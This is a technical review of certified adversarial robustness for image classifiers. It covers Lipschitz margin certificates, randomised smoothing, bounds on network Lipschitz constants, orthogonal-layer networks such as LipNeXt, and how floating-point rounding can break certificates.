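Since every misclassified example has a cross-entropy of at least log 2, a correct prediction cannot flip at any distance less than

√( 2(log 2 − φ_γ(z0)) / γ ),

provided that φ_γ(z0) is below log 2. With more than two classes the formula may be too cautious, because the true class can then win with a probability below one half. Like the average-loss certificate, it is invalid if the inner search stops short of the maximum.

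In the running example, the model is right whenever z is positive, so the true distance from z0 = 1 to the decision boundary is 1. The table compares the radii from different bounds.

| Bound | Certified radius |
|---|---|
| Global Lipschitz constant of the loss, L0 = 2 | 0.28 |
| Surrogate with γ = 4 | 0.53 |
| Local slope of the loss | 0.75 |
| Gradient at z0 and L_zz = 1 | 0.85 |
| Surrogate with γ = 1 | 1.0 |
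| Score margin | 1.0 |

The loss must rise by 0.566 before the prediction flips. Dividing this by L0 gives a radius of 0.28, which is conservative because the slope never exceeds 1 before the boundary. Applying Hein and Andriushchenko's local argument to the loss raises the radius to 0.75. Starting from the actual slope at z0 and letting it grow at the rate L_zz gives a radius of 0.85.

The surrogate's bound on the loss is exact only at the worst-case feature. With γ = 4, that feature is just 0.067 from z0, and beyond it the term γr²/2 grows much faster than the loss does. With γ = 1, the worst-case feature is z = 0, on the decision boundary, so the bound is exact where the prediction flips. Lowering the penalty further does not help. At γ = 0.5, the worst-case feature is far on the wrong side and the surrogate is about 2.0, well above log 2, so the formula gives no radius. The certificate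 can use a different penalty from training, so one can try several values and keep the largest radius.

The score margin gives the exact distance without such a search. The difference between the two scores, 2z, is linear, so the distance is its value of 2 divided by its slope of 2. The loss is a curved function of that difference, and the weaker bounds in the table are less accurate because they replace the curve with a parabola or a line at its steepest slope. In a deep network the scores are also curved, and the margin certificate loses its advantage if the only available L is loose.

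### Curvature certificates

Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*, use a penalty in the same way but apply it to the scores. Let f = F_c − F_j, which is positive at z0 and zero on the boundary with class j. Finding the nearest point where f is zero is a non-convex problem. They replace it with

d(η) = min over z of [ ½‖z − z0‖² + η f(z) ], for a number η > 0.

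At any boundary point f is zero, so the bracket equals half the squared distance from z0. The minimum over all z is at most this value, so the boundary is at least √(2d(η)) from z0 whenever d(η) is positive.

Computing d(η) is easy if f does not curve downward too sharply. If no eigenvalue of its Hessian is below −k, the bracket is convex for every η up to 1/k, so gradient descent can find its minimum, and one can search over η for the largest radius. Setting γ = 1/η turns d(η) into −φ_γ/γ, where φ_γ is the robust surrogate for the loss −f. The limit on η becomes γ ≥ k, the familiar threshold for the penalty, and the radius is given by the surrogate formula with 0 in place of log 2.

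If the minimiser for the best η lies on the boundary, which is easy to check, the radius is exact because the classifier ties at that distance. The same method works for attacks by minimising f plus a penalty on distance. If the solution lies at distance ρ from z0, no perturbation of length ρ or less lowers f further.

Singla and Feizi derived a bound on a network's curvature from its weights and penalised that bound during training. With the penalty, the certificate against the chosen rival class was exact for 44% of MNIST images with a two-layer network, 23% with three layers and 20% with four. Without it, the figures were 2.2%, 0.12% and 0.01%. The attack method found a provably worst perturbation of length 0.5 for every image. Accuracy without attacks fell by about 0.5 percentage points with two layers and 3 with four.

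The radius depends on how the network was trained as well as on the certificate. For an ordinary four-layer network, the average radius was 0.005, far below the 0.195 from CROWN, an earlier method based on bounds on slope. After training with the curvature penalty, the average radius was 1.05, compared with 0.41 from CROWN. The experiments normally measured the radius only against the class with the second-highest score, but a complete certificate needs the smallest radius over all rival classes, because a class with a lower score can have a nearer boundary.

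The approach needs smooth activations, although the same paper gives a separate method for two-layer ReLU networks. The curvature bound also multiplies the norms of successive layers, so it loosens as networks get deeper.

### Randomised smoothing as a Lipschitz bound

Randomised smoothing builds a new classifier whose slope is limited by construction, rather than bounding the slope of a given network. Given any classifier, let p_k(z) be the probability that it outputs class k when Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ is added to every coordinate of z. The smoothed classifier outputs the class with the largest p_k(z).

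Let Φ(t) be the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t. The central result is that Φ⁻¹(p_k(z)), a stretched version of the class probability, has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ for any original classifier. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) gives a short proof.

When σ = 1, the slope of p_k in a direction u of length one is the average of X·u over all draws of the noise vector X, counting a draw as zero if it does not produce class k. For a given p_k, this average is largest when class k covers the draws with the largest X·u, which are those with X·u ≥ −Φ⁻¹(p_k), because any other arrangement would replace larger values with smaller ones. The maximum is h(Φ⁻¹(p_k)), where h(t) = exp(−t²/2)/√(2π) is the normal density. By the chain rule, the slope of Φ⁻¹(p_k) is the slope of p_k divided by h(Φ⁻¹(p_k)), so it is at most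 1. Noise with standard deviation σ scales every distance by σ, which changes the limit to 1/σ.

The certified radius follows in one step. Let p_A and p_B be the probabilities of the winning class and the runner-up at z0. A perturbation δ lowers Φ⁻¹ of the winner's probability by at most ‖δ‖/σ and raises that of any rival by at most the same amount. The gap therefore closes at a rate of at most 2/σ, and the prediction cannot change within

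R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

This is a margin certificate, with the factor 2 because the limit applies to each score separately. Stretching the probabilities with Φ⁻¹ lets the radius grow without bound as p_A approaches 1. A radius computed directly from the probabilities never exceeds 0.63σ, because their Lipschitz constant is √(2/π)/σ and the margin between them is at most 1.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, first derived this radius by finding the worst classifier consistent with p_A and p_B. With two classes, that classifier is linear and its boundary is perpendicular to the perturbation. Its prediction changes just beyond R, so the two probabilities alone cannot guarantee a larger radius. In the running example, the classifier is linear and p_A = Φ(1/σ), so the radius is exactly 1 for every σ.

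Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues run the network on many noisy copies of the input and use a lower confidence bound on p_A in the formula. The guarantee is probabilistic because an unlucky sample can put this bound above the true p_A. If the bound is correct, no attack within R can succeed.

Large radii take a lot of computation to certify because p_A must be shown to be very close to 1. If σ = 0.5 and all of 1,000 noisy copies receive the same class, p_A is at least 0.993 with 99.9% confidence, and the radius is 1.23. If all of 100,000 copies do, the bound on p_A rises to 0.99993 and the radius to 1.91. A hundred times as much computation adds only about 55% to the radius. More noise gives a larger radius for the same p_A, but it also makes images harder to classify. On ImageNet, the best certified accuracy that Cohen and colleagues report is 49%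 at radius 0.5 and 12% at radius 3.

The guarantee covers only the smoothed classifier, and the original network may remain easy to fool. A user who wants the protection must therefore deploy the smoothed classifier and accept the extra computation of sampling at every prediction.

### Stable predictions can be wrong

A certificate shows that a prediction is stable, but a stable prediction may be wrong. If the running example's feature is −1 instead of 1, the model picks the wrong class, but the gap between its scores is still 2 and the certified radius is still 1. A classifier that always gives the same answer has an infinite radius at every input. Brau and colleagues point out that certifying correctness would require knowing the true label when the model is in use. The surrogate formula assumes a known label, so without one, the predicted class must take its place and the result shows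 only stability.

Researchers report certified robust accuracy, which counts a test example only if the model classifies it correctly and its certified radius is at least as large as the perturbation size being tested. This is a lower bound on true robust accuracy, since a prediction can be robust to every perturbation of that size without anyone being able to prove it.

Certificates are also proved for exact arithmetic, but the programs that compute them round numbers and may contain bugs. Brau and colleagues report that Tobler and colleagues found exploitable flaws in the reference code for one method. In one demonstration, the code certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, but attacks within that radius succeeded at an even higher rate.

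### Certified detection

An attacker may have altered an input before it reaches a deployed model. If the certified radius around the altered input exceeds ε, the largest perturbation the attacker can make, the original input lies within that radius and receives the same prediction. A model could therefore answer only when the certified radius exceeds ε and reject all other inputs.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, develop this idea. Suppose an attack moves a clean input x of class c to x̂, which the model assigns to class a. The difference F_c − F_a falls from at least M(x) to at most −M(x̂), so

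M(x̂) ≤ √2·L‖x̂ − x‖ − M(x).

The defender does not know x, but M(x) cannot be negative, so rejecting every input with a margin of at most √2·Lε catches every successful attack of length up to ε. But the detector also rejects clean inputs near a boundary. On a CIFAR-10 network with a known Lipschitz constant, it rejected 31.5% of clean images at ε = 0.3 and 95% at ε = 1.

The paper compares this with a rule based on the network's own certified radius, which rejected 59% of clean images at ε = 0.3. A margin is at most √2·Lε exactly when the margin-certified radius is at most ε. On the same network, the difference must therefore come from how the two methods calculate the radius, and it does not show that detection is easier than certification.

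For ordinary networks without a usable global constant, the method estimates a local one, L′, from the scores at the input and at nearby points that the defender generates. The guarantee then holds for an attack only if L′ is large enough for the pair x and x̂. A defender cannot check this because x is unknown, so only an experimenter can measure the "certified" share. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network at ε = 0.1, the two detectors rejected every successful attack in the test and about 30% of clean images. The condition held for about three quarters of the attacks, and the evidence for the others is only empirical. At ε = 0.5, the detectors rejected about 93% of clean images. Training the classifier adversarially reduced this to 32% for one detector, because it moved clean images further from the decision boundaries.

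### Cheaper certificates that hold on average

Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, reduce the computation that smoothing requires by weakening its guarantee. Their proxy certificate replaces most of the sampling with a quick test on one noisy copy of the input, such as whether the model's top score exceeds a threshold. They use unlabelled clean examples to set the threshold so that, on average, at most a chosen share of inputs pass the test even though an attack has changed their prediction.

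Attacked inputs differ from the clean examples used to set the threshold, but the Lipschitz result for smoothing limits how much an attack can raise the error rate. A perturbation of length r can raise the probability of any event from p to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + r/σ). For r = 0.14 and σ = 0.5, a false-approval rate of 2.7% on clean data with noise can therefore rise to at most 5% under attack. The bound applies to average rates because it is concave in p, so the average of the bounds for individual inputs is at most the bound computed from the average p.

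With these settings on ImageNet, ordinary smoothing certified 70% of inputs with 1,950 network runs per certificate, while the proxy approved 56% with one run. Choosing the predicted class took another 50 runs in both cases, so the whole procedure took about 39 times less computation with the proxy. A second version, which runs the full certificate whenever the proxy rejects an input, approved 72% but took only 2.4 times less computation than ordinary smoothing.

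The proxy saves work but gives a weaker guarantee for a particular input. Ordinary smoothing controls the risk of error for each input separately, while the proxy's 5% limit is an average over inputs and over the examples used to set the threshold, so false approvals could all fall on one kind of image. The limit also counts false approvals as a share of all inputs. If the proxy approves 56% of inputs, up to about 9% of those approvals could be false. The limit holds only if the clean inputs resemble the examples used to set the threshold, and an attacker who can choose which images to submit, as well as how to alter them, can break that assumption.

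## Computing and enforcing a network's Lipschitz constant

The margin certificate divides by a Lipschitz constant, so an overestimate makes the certified radius needlessly small and an underestimate makes the certificate invalid. No efficient method finds the exact constant of an arbitrary network. Researchers therefore either compute an upper bound for a trained network or build networks whose constant they know in advance.

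If the scores have Lipschitz constant L, the loss's constant L0 is at most √2·L, because the gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the scores has norm at most √2. If the feature set is convex, the earlier displacement bound then puts the worst-case feature within √2·L/γ of the original.

### Multiplying the layers

Suppose the first layer f1 has constant K1 and the second layer f2 has constant K2. Then

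‖f2(f1(z)) − f2(f1(z′))‖ ≤ K2 ‖f1(z) − f1(z′)‖ ≤ K2 K1 ‖z − z′‖.

Repeating the step shows that a network's constant is at most the product of its layers' constants. For a linear layer Wz + b, the constant is the spectral norm ‖W‖, the largest factor by which W stretches any vector. The bias b cancels when one output is subtracted from another. ReLU and tanh have slopes between 0 and 1, so each contributes a factor of 1. In the running example, the layers are multiplication by 2, with constant 2, and the function log(1 + exp(−t)), with constant 1 because its slope never exceeds 1 in size. The product of these constants is 2, which equals L0.

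The bound is usually loose because the layers do not all reach their largest stretch on the same input. Take the two-layer network

f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1),

which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and is flat elsewhere. Its constant is 1. The weights of the first layer are (1, 1) and those of the second are (1, −1), each with norm √2, so the layer product is 2. Kuang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias*, give a more extreme case: y = ReLU(1000x) followed by ReLU(−1000y). The product is a million, but y is never negative, so the output is always zero and the true constant is 0. In the earlier experiments they cite, the product was too large by factors ranging from about 100 to more than 10²⁰.

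Some of the excess comes from how the weights are scaled. Dividing a ReLU's incoming weights and bias by a positive number and multiplying its outgoing weights by the same number changes the layer product but not the network's function. Kuang and colleagues searched for the rescaling of a small MNIST network that gives the smallest product. This lowered the product from 26.78 to 21.94 in 31 seconds, while ECLipsE, a more sophisticated method, gave a bound of 17.88 in nearly five minutes.

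The usual way to estimate one layer's spectral norm is the power method, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by WᵀW and measures how much W stretches the result. Its estimates approach the norm from below. If W stretches one direction by 2 and a perpendicular one by 1, the norm is 2, and starting midway between the two directions gives estimates of 1.58, 1.96 and 1.997. Brau and colleagues warn that stopping early therefore inflates every certified radius. Gram iteration approaches the norm from above. It starts with the square root of the sum of W's squared entries, which is never below the spectral norm. It then reduces the excess by repeatedly multiplying the matrix by its own transpose, recomputing that quantity and taking the matching root. In the same example it gives 2.24, 2.03 and 2.001, which are all upper bounds, so stopping early doesn't inflate the radius.

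### Semidefinite bounds

A tighter bound must use more information about the activations. In the two-layer example, let the input change by a, and let u1 and u2 be the resulting changes in the two ReLUs' outputs. A ReLU's output moves in the same direction as its input and never further, so u1(a − u1) ≥ 0 and u2(a − u2) ≥ 0. The network's output changes by u1 − u2, and

a² − (u1 − u2)² = 2u1(a − u1) + 2u2(a − u2) + (a − u1 − u2)².

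No term on the right can be negative, so the output never changes by more than the input. This proves the exact constant, 1.

LipSDP, which Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*, automates the search for such proofs. It attaches a non-negative multiplier to each neuron's inequality (both multipliers are 2 above) and finds the smallest L for which

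L²‖a‖² − ‖change in output‖² − (the weighted sum of the inequalities)

is never negative. This is a semidefinite program, a convex problem whose constraint is that a certain matrix has no eigenvalue of the wrong sign, so a solver can find the global optimum.

The neurons' inequalities do not include the biases, so the bound has to hold for the worst possible biases. If the second ReLU's bias changes from −1 to 0, the example becomes ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), whose Lipschitz constant is 0, but LipSDP still gives 1. Kuang and colleagues prove that this gap can grow in proportion to the number of neurons in a layer.

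Fazlyab and colleagues found that on MNIST networks the LipSDP bound almost equalled the norm of the product of all the weight matrices, and concluded that the bound was nearly exact. However, that norm is not a valid lower bound on the Lipschitz constant of a ReLU network. For the network that always outputs zero, the norm is a million but the Lipschitz constant is zero. The comparison does show that LipSDP comes close to the best bound that can be derived from only the weights and the limits on the activation functions' slopes.

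They also proposed a version with extra constraints on pairs of neurons, which was meant to be more accurate. Pauli, Koch and colleagues (2020) disproved it in *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds* with a two-neuron tanh network that resembles a cosine. The network's steepest slope is about 1, but arbitrarily small constants satisfy the program. The extra constraints wrongly imply that if two neurons' inputs change equally, their outputs do too. In the two-layer example, both inputs always change by a, so the constraints would force u1 = u2 and give a false constant of 0. The versions with one multiplier per neuron or per layer remain valid.

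Computation limits LipSDP to fairly small networks. With one multiplier per neuron, it took about 12 minutes for a single layer of 3,000 neurons. A 500-layer network with 50,000 neurons also took about 12 minutes, but only after the researchers split it into five-layer blocks and multiplied the blocks' bounds. Newer methods need less computation. According to *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026), EP-LipSDP rewrites the program as an eigenvalue problem without loosening the bound, while ECLipsE-Fast is faster than ECLipsE but usually gives looser bounds. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) gets tighter bounds by restricting the inputs to a region. Methods of this family still scale much less well than the layer product, according to *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025).

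### Sampled estimates

For large networks, one can instead measure slopes at random points. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* introduced CLEVER, which samples gradients of the score differences in a ball around an input. It estimates the steepest slope in the ball using extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, then divides the margin by that estimate. The resulting scores agreed well with the perturbation sizes that attacks needed.

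The largest slope CLEVER samples can never exceed the true maximum, and its statistical extrapolation may still fall short. Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, showed that the estimate can fail badly when a vulnerable network first rounds its inputs to a fine staircase of values, with very steep ramps between the steps to keep the function Lipschitz. The predictions hardly change, but almost every sampled gradient is zero. With one input feature and ramps that cover a ten-millionth of the line, 100,000 samples have only about a 1% chance of hitting a ramp. If they all miss, CLEVER would treat the network as constant and therefore highly robust.

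Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) responded in *On Extensions of CLEVER* by using the gradient of a differentiable substitute for such a transformation. They demonstrated this on a 121-layer ImageNet network. The method works if the user knows which part of the network hides the gradient. Goodfellow had objected that numerical saturation can hide it without any warning, and the extension does not solve that problem. Sampling can help compare models, but it does not provide the upper bound that a certificate needs.

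### Layers that cannot stretch

If every layer has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so does the network, and there is no need to compute the product of the layer constants. Dividing each weight matrix by its spectral norm achieves this, but the normalized matrix shrinks vectors in every direction except those it stretches most. A component that is halved in each of 32 layers almost disappears. Orthogonal matrices, which satisfy WᵀW = I, avoid this loss because they preserve the length of every vector.

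Ordinary gradient descent does not keep a matrix orthogonal, so many methods train an unrestricted matrix θ and convert it into an orthogonal one. Two of them start from A = θ − θᵀ, which is skew-symmetric, meaning that Aᵀ = −A. The Cayley construction is

W = (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹.

Transposing W flips the sign of A, which gives the inverse of W, so W is orthogonal. The exponential construction is W = exp(A) = I + A + A²/2 + …, and its transpose, exp(−A), is also its inverse. In two dimensions, both constructions give rotations. If the off-diagonal entries of A are 1 and −1, Cayley gives a quarter turn and the exponential gives a turn of one radian, about 57 degrees. Cayley requires inverting a matrix, while the exponential requires computing a series. For convolutions, the Cayley method works on Fourier transforms of the image, while the exponential method, SOC, has to compute its series for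 every input.

Near-orthogonal layers are cheaper. The almost-orthogonal layer, AOL, divides column i of θ by √D_i, where D_i is the sum of the absolute values in row i of θᵀθ. To see why the result never stretches a vector v, let u_i = v_i/√D_i and bound each product |u_i u_j| by (u_i² + u_j²)/2. This gives

‖Wv‖² ≤ Σ_ij |(θᵀθ)_ij| |u_i| |u_j| ≤ Σ_i D_i u_i² = ‖v‖².

For θ with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), the new matrix preserves length in one direction and scales lengths in the perpendicular direction by 0.41. If the columns of θ are perpendicular, the new matrix is orthogonal. Hu and colleagues report that layers built this way become nearly orthogonal by the end of training.

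Another design, the convex potential layer, computes x − (2/‖θ‖²)θᵀ ReLU(θx + b). This is a gradient step on a convex function whose gradient has Lipschitz constant at most ‖θ‖². Gradient steps of size up to 2/‖θ‖² on such a function never move two points further apart.

Activations can also shorten vectors. A ReLU does this by setting negative values to zero, so a stack of norm-limited ReLU layers cannot reproduce the absolute value, whose slope always has size 1. GroupSort preserves length because it only reorders the values within small groups. With groups of two, it is called MinMax. Brau and colleagues cite proofs that GroupSort networks can approximate any Lipschitz function with a single output, and that ReLU networks with constant 1 can too if they have residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. The GroupSort proof limits the maximum norm instead of Euclidean length,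 and neither proof covers networks with several outputs. Kuang and colleagues use an activation that turns t into the pair (cos t, sin t), which preserves the length of small changes. When they trained with a limit on the plain layer product, they reached lower cross-entropy than four specialised methods at most of the limits they tested.

A Lipschitz constant of 1 bounds how far the worst-case feature can move, but it does not make that feature easy to find. Networks that use sorting or absolute values generally have no finite L_zz because these operations have kinks, so no penalty guarantees a concave inner problem.

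### How LipNeXt works

Converting θ into an orthogonal matrix at every step takes a lot of computation, which has kept Lipschitz networks small. LipNeXt, which Hu and colleagues released in January 2026, stores orthogonal matrices directly and updates them in a way that keeps them orthogonal. It has up to two billion parameters.

An ordinary gradient step does not. Moving from the identity matrix by 0.1 in a single off-diagonal entry gives a matrix that stretches some vectors by 5%. Over 32 such layers, the layer product would reach about 5. LipNeXt therefore removes the part of the gradient G that would stretch the current matrix X, leaving

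R = G − X(XᵀG + GᵀX)/2.

XᵀR is skew-symmetric, so its exponential is a rotation. With step size η, the update is

X ← X exp(−(η/2) XᵀR),

and a product of orthogonal matrices is orthogonal. In practice, the method uses a version of the Adam optimiser, which rescales each entry of the gradient separately. That can break the skew symmetry, so the result must be made skew-symmetric again before the exponential. The paper's formula for the update includes this step, but its printed pseudocode leaves it out.

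Because the updates are small, a few terms of the exponential series are enough. LipNeXt uses I + A + A²/2 for the smallest updates and adds terms as A grows. In two dimensions, this formula stretches vectors by a factor of about 1 + a⁴/8 for a rotation by angle a. At the largest update for which LipNeXt uses it, the error is about two parts in ten million per step, or 0.1% after 5,000 steps. Once per pass through the data, the algorithm removes the accumulated error by replacing each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one. It also periodically adds up the recent rotations and applies half the total, which moves the weights back halfway along their recent path. Leaving out either measure lowered certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by just under one percentage point at radius 36/255.

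LipNeXt also has to combine information from neighbouring pixels. Ordinary convolutions do this with weighted sums, but Hu and colleagues argue that a convolution of one channel, with edges that wrap around, preserves length only if its kernel has a single non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution just shifts the image. Their proof has a gap, and the claim fails when the kernel is as wide as the image. For example, the kernel (−1/3, 2/3, 2/3) preserves length on a ring of three pixels. The claim does hold for small kernels, because preserving length requires the kernel to be perpendicular to every shifted copy of itself. If a kernel has several non-zero entries, there is a shift at which only the first and last of them overlap, and their product is not zero. For a 3 × 3 kernel, the claim holds if the image is at least five pixels wide and high.

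Each block of LipNeXt performs these steps:

1. Add a learned number to each pixel position, so that later layers can tell positions apart.
2. Mix the channels with an orthogonal matrix R.
3. Shift one sixteenth of the channels by one pixel in each of the four directions, leaving three quarters in place.
4. Undo the mixing with Rᵀ, apply another orthogonal matrix M and add a bias.
5. Apply β-Abs, which takes the absolute value of a fraction β of the channels and leaves the rest unchanged.

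Adding constants does not affect the Lipschitz constant, and none of the other steps can increase the distance between two inputs. With β = 1/2 and suitable rotations before and after, β-Abs equals MinMax. For a pair (x1, x2), the first rotation computes the difference and the sum, the absolute value removes the sign of the difference, and rotating back gives the larger number followed by the smaller.

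The shifts affect certified robust accuracy far more than the choice of activation does. On CIFAR-10 at radius 36/255, accuracy was 73.2% with the standard design, 53.6% with no shifts and 67.4% with every channel shifted. Replacing the standard design's β-Abs activation (β = 3/4) with MinMax reduced accuracy only to 72.7%.

### Certified accuracy on image benchmarks

The usual radii are small. A perturbation of length 36/255 spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image changes each colour value by about 0.65 on the scale from 0 to 255. A perturbation of length 1 spread evenly over a 224 × 224 colour image changes each value by about the same amount. The change could be visible if an attacker concentrated it on a few pixels instead.

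The table gives results on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. LiResNet and BRONet are Lipschitz networks that predate LipNeXt. LipNeXt used a separately trained model for each radius, so each certified figure has its own clean accuracy, the share of unaltered images classified correctly.

| Model | Parameters | Certified, radius 1 | Clean | Certified, radius 36/255 | Clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
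| LiResNet | 51 million | 14.2% | 18.8% | 35.0% | 45.6% |
| BRONet | 86 million | – | – | 37.6% | 49.3% |
| BRONet, with generated images | 86 million | – | – | 40.7% | 52.3% |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | 21.1% | 40.2% | 40.3% | 55.9% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 22.4% | 41.0% | 41.2% | 57.0% |

At radius 1, LipNeXt more than doubled LiResNet's clean accuracy and raised certified accuracy by 8 points. At the smaller radius, Hu and colleagues claim a gain of 3 points, but their table shows a gain of only 0.5 points over BRONet trained with extra images from a generative model. LipNeXt used no extra images but had over 20 times as many parameters. Its design makes a model of that size practical to train. On the same hardware, one pass through the data took 17.8 minutes for the two-billion-parameter model and 10.5 minutes for BRONet.

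Results on CIFAR-10 without extra data show a trade-off between radii.

| Model | Parameters | Clean | Certified, 36/255 | Certified, 72/255 | Certified, 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley | 21 million | 74.6% | 61.4% | 46.4% | 32.1% |
| SOC | 27 million | 76.3% | 62.6% | 48.7% | 36.0% |
| AOL | 136 million | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
| BRONet | 68 million | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
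| LipNeXt | 64 million | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |

The larger LipNeXt is better at the smallest radius and worse at the other two. AOL has the highest certified accuracy at the largest radius but the lowest clean accuracy. LipNeXt leads BRONet only modestly at a similar size, so much of its advantage at 36/255 comes from scale. With generated images and 512 million parameters, LipNeXt reached 92.7% clean accuracy and 81.7% certified accuracy at 36/255.

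### Comparison with randomised smoothing

Hu and colleagues object that up to about 0.1% of randomised smoothing's certificates may be false and that each certificate takes thousands or tens of thousands of network runs. As a result, most studies test no more than 1,000 images. A Lipschitz network can certify an image with one run and no sampling.

Smoothing still has higher certified accuracy on ImageNet, at least at small radii. Cohen and colleagues certified 49% at radius 0.5, so their method certifies at least 49% at the smaller radius of 36/255, where LipNeXt certifies 41.2%. Smoothing also works with any network, including those whose Lipschitz constant is unknown or infinite.

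Later work in 2026 made certification faster. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces much of the sampling with a local linear approximation of the network. It reports certification nearly ten times as fast as standard smoothing, with higher certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) uses the structure of a pretrained network's internal representations. On ImageNet, it outperformed every earlier method in its comparison except those that remove the noise with diffusion models, and it ran 9 to 12 times as fast as the diffusion-based methods. As of October 2026, smoothing and Lipschitz networks were still the two leading approaches to Euclidean perturbations, according to *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin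 Analysis with Certification*.

### Attention has no global constant

Standard attention, the transformer layer that combines information across a text or image, has no finite Lipschitz constant. It replaces each token's vector with a weighted average of all the tokens' vectors, and the weights depend on products of those vectors. Changing one token's vector therefore changes both the values in the average and their weights.

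If three tokens have one feature each and all the learned weights are 1, the output for the first token is the average of the three values, with each value x_j weighted in proportion to exp(x1·x_j), where x1 is the first token's value. Suppose the other two values are a and −a. At x1 = 0, the three values are weighted equally, and the slope of the output with respect to x1 is (2a² + 1)/3. This is 67 for a = 10 and 6,667 for a = 100, so no single Lipschitz constant holds for every a.

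Dot-product attention has a finite Lipschitz constant if its inputs are bounded, but the constant may be very large. Replacing the dot products with negative squared distances makes the layer Lipschitz, but the bound worsens as the sequence gets longer. LipsFormer instead uses a scaled cosine similarity, and it replaces layer normalisation, whose slope grows without limit as a token's features approach the same value. According to Brau and colleagues, nobody has certified a transformer at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. LipNeXt borrows the layout of modern transformers but uses shifts in place of attention. The global guarantees therefore do not apply directly to ordinary language models.

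### When rounding breaks a certificate

Rounding affects the network as well as the program that certifies it. A rounded network is not a Lipschitz function, because its output can jump by a fixed amount between arbitrarily close inputs. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) asked whether the slack in Lipschitz bounds is enough to absorb these jumps.

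Murray found that even a formally verified certifier that itself uses exact arithmetic can issue false certificates. For normally trained networks run in standard 32-bit arithmetic, these occurred only at radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶, far too small to matter. At the standard radii, a search found no false certificate for any test image.

An attacker who controls the weights can cause much larger errors. Murray added one million to every neuron in the last hidden layer of an MNIST network and subtracted the effect in the output layer. In exact arithmetic, the two changes almost cancel and the Lipschitz bound stays the same. But 32-bit floating-point numbers near one million are 0.0625 apart, so rounding errors overwhelm small differences between scores. The network still classified 98.33% of test images correctly, and the certifier declared 9,549 of the 10,000 robust at radius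 0.3. For 24 of those, Murray found another image within that radius that the network classified differently. A similar attack on a CIFAR-10 network produced 370 false certificates, or 7.9% of those issued.

Murray's remedy requires the margin to exceed the usual Lipschitz term plus a bound on the rounding error over the whole ball. It rejected every known false certificate. The share of images both certified and correctly classified fell from 95.40% to 95.17% on MNIST and from 35.95% to 16.96% on CIFAR-10, although measuring the actual rounding error before deployment raised the CIFAR-10 figure to 27.52%. The method certified nothing in 16-bit arithmetic.

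This is a concern for LipNeXt, which trains in bfloat16, a format with only eight significant binary digits. Murray's certifier rejects any layer whose number of inputs times the relative rounding error is 1 or more. For a layer with 4,096 channels in bfloat16, that product is 16. LipNeXt's certified figures therefore apply to the network as computed in exact arithmetic. Running the trained network in higher precision would reduce the rounding error, but a complete certificate would still need a bound on it.

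### Model size and the law of robustness

Bubeck and Sellke's law of robustness gives one reason to expect Lipschitz networks to benefit from scale. As More, Das and colleagues (2026) explain in *Does Order Matter*, a network with a bounded Lipschitz constant needs on the order of nd parameters to fit n noisy examples with d input values each. Without that bound, far fewer parameters can be enough. The theorem assumes that the inputs are spread out in a way typical of high-dimensional distributions such as the Gaussian.

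For CIFAR-10, nd is about 150 million, which is between the sizes of the two LipNeXt models in the table. For ImageNet at 224 × 224 pixels, it is about 190 billion, nearly 100 times the size of the largest LipNeXt. These numbers are not thresholds for useful performance, because natural images vary in far fewer ways than their pixel count suggests, and the law applies only to models whose training error is below the noise level in the labels.

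A later result by Wu and colleagues does not require the assumption about the distribution, but its lower bound on the Lipschitz constant grows only as n^(1/d). For CIFAR-10, n^(1/d) is 1.004, so the bound has almost no practical use.

LipNeXt's scaling experiments are consistent with the law. On 400 ImageNet classes at radius 1, making the network four times as wide raised certified accuracy from 22.9% to 30.0% and clean accuracy from 40.5% to 51.7%. This is weak evidence for the law, because ordinary networks also improve with size. Under the law, size is also necessary but not sufficient, and the larger CIFAR-10 model did worse at the two larger radii.

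### Do Lipschitz limits cost too much accuracy?

Critics of Lipschitz networks point to their weak results on large datasets. Even LipNeXt classifies only 57% of unaltered ImageNet images correctly, while ordinary networks exceed 80%.

Limiting the Lipschitz constant does not by itself rule out any Lipschitz classifier, because dividing all of a network's scores by its Lipschitz constant gives a constant of 1 without changing any prediction. Accuracy falls when training also requires large margins, because the classifier must then keep its decision boundaries away from the data. The ImageNet results fit this explanation. The same LipNeXt architecture has 57.0% clean accuracy when trained for radius 36/255 and 41.0% when trained for radius 1, so part of the loss comes from the requested radius.

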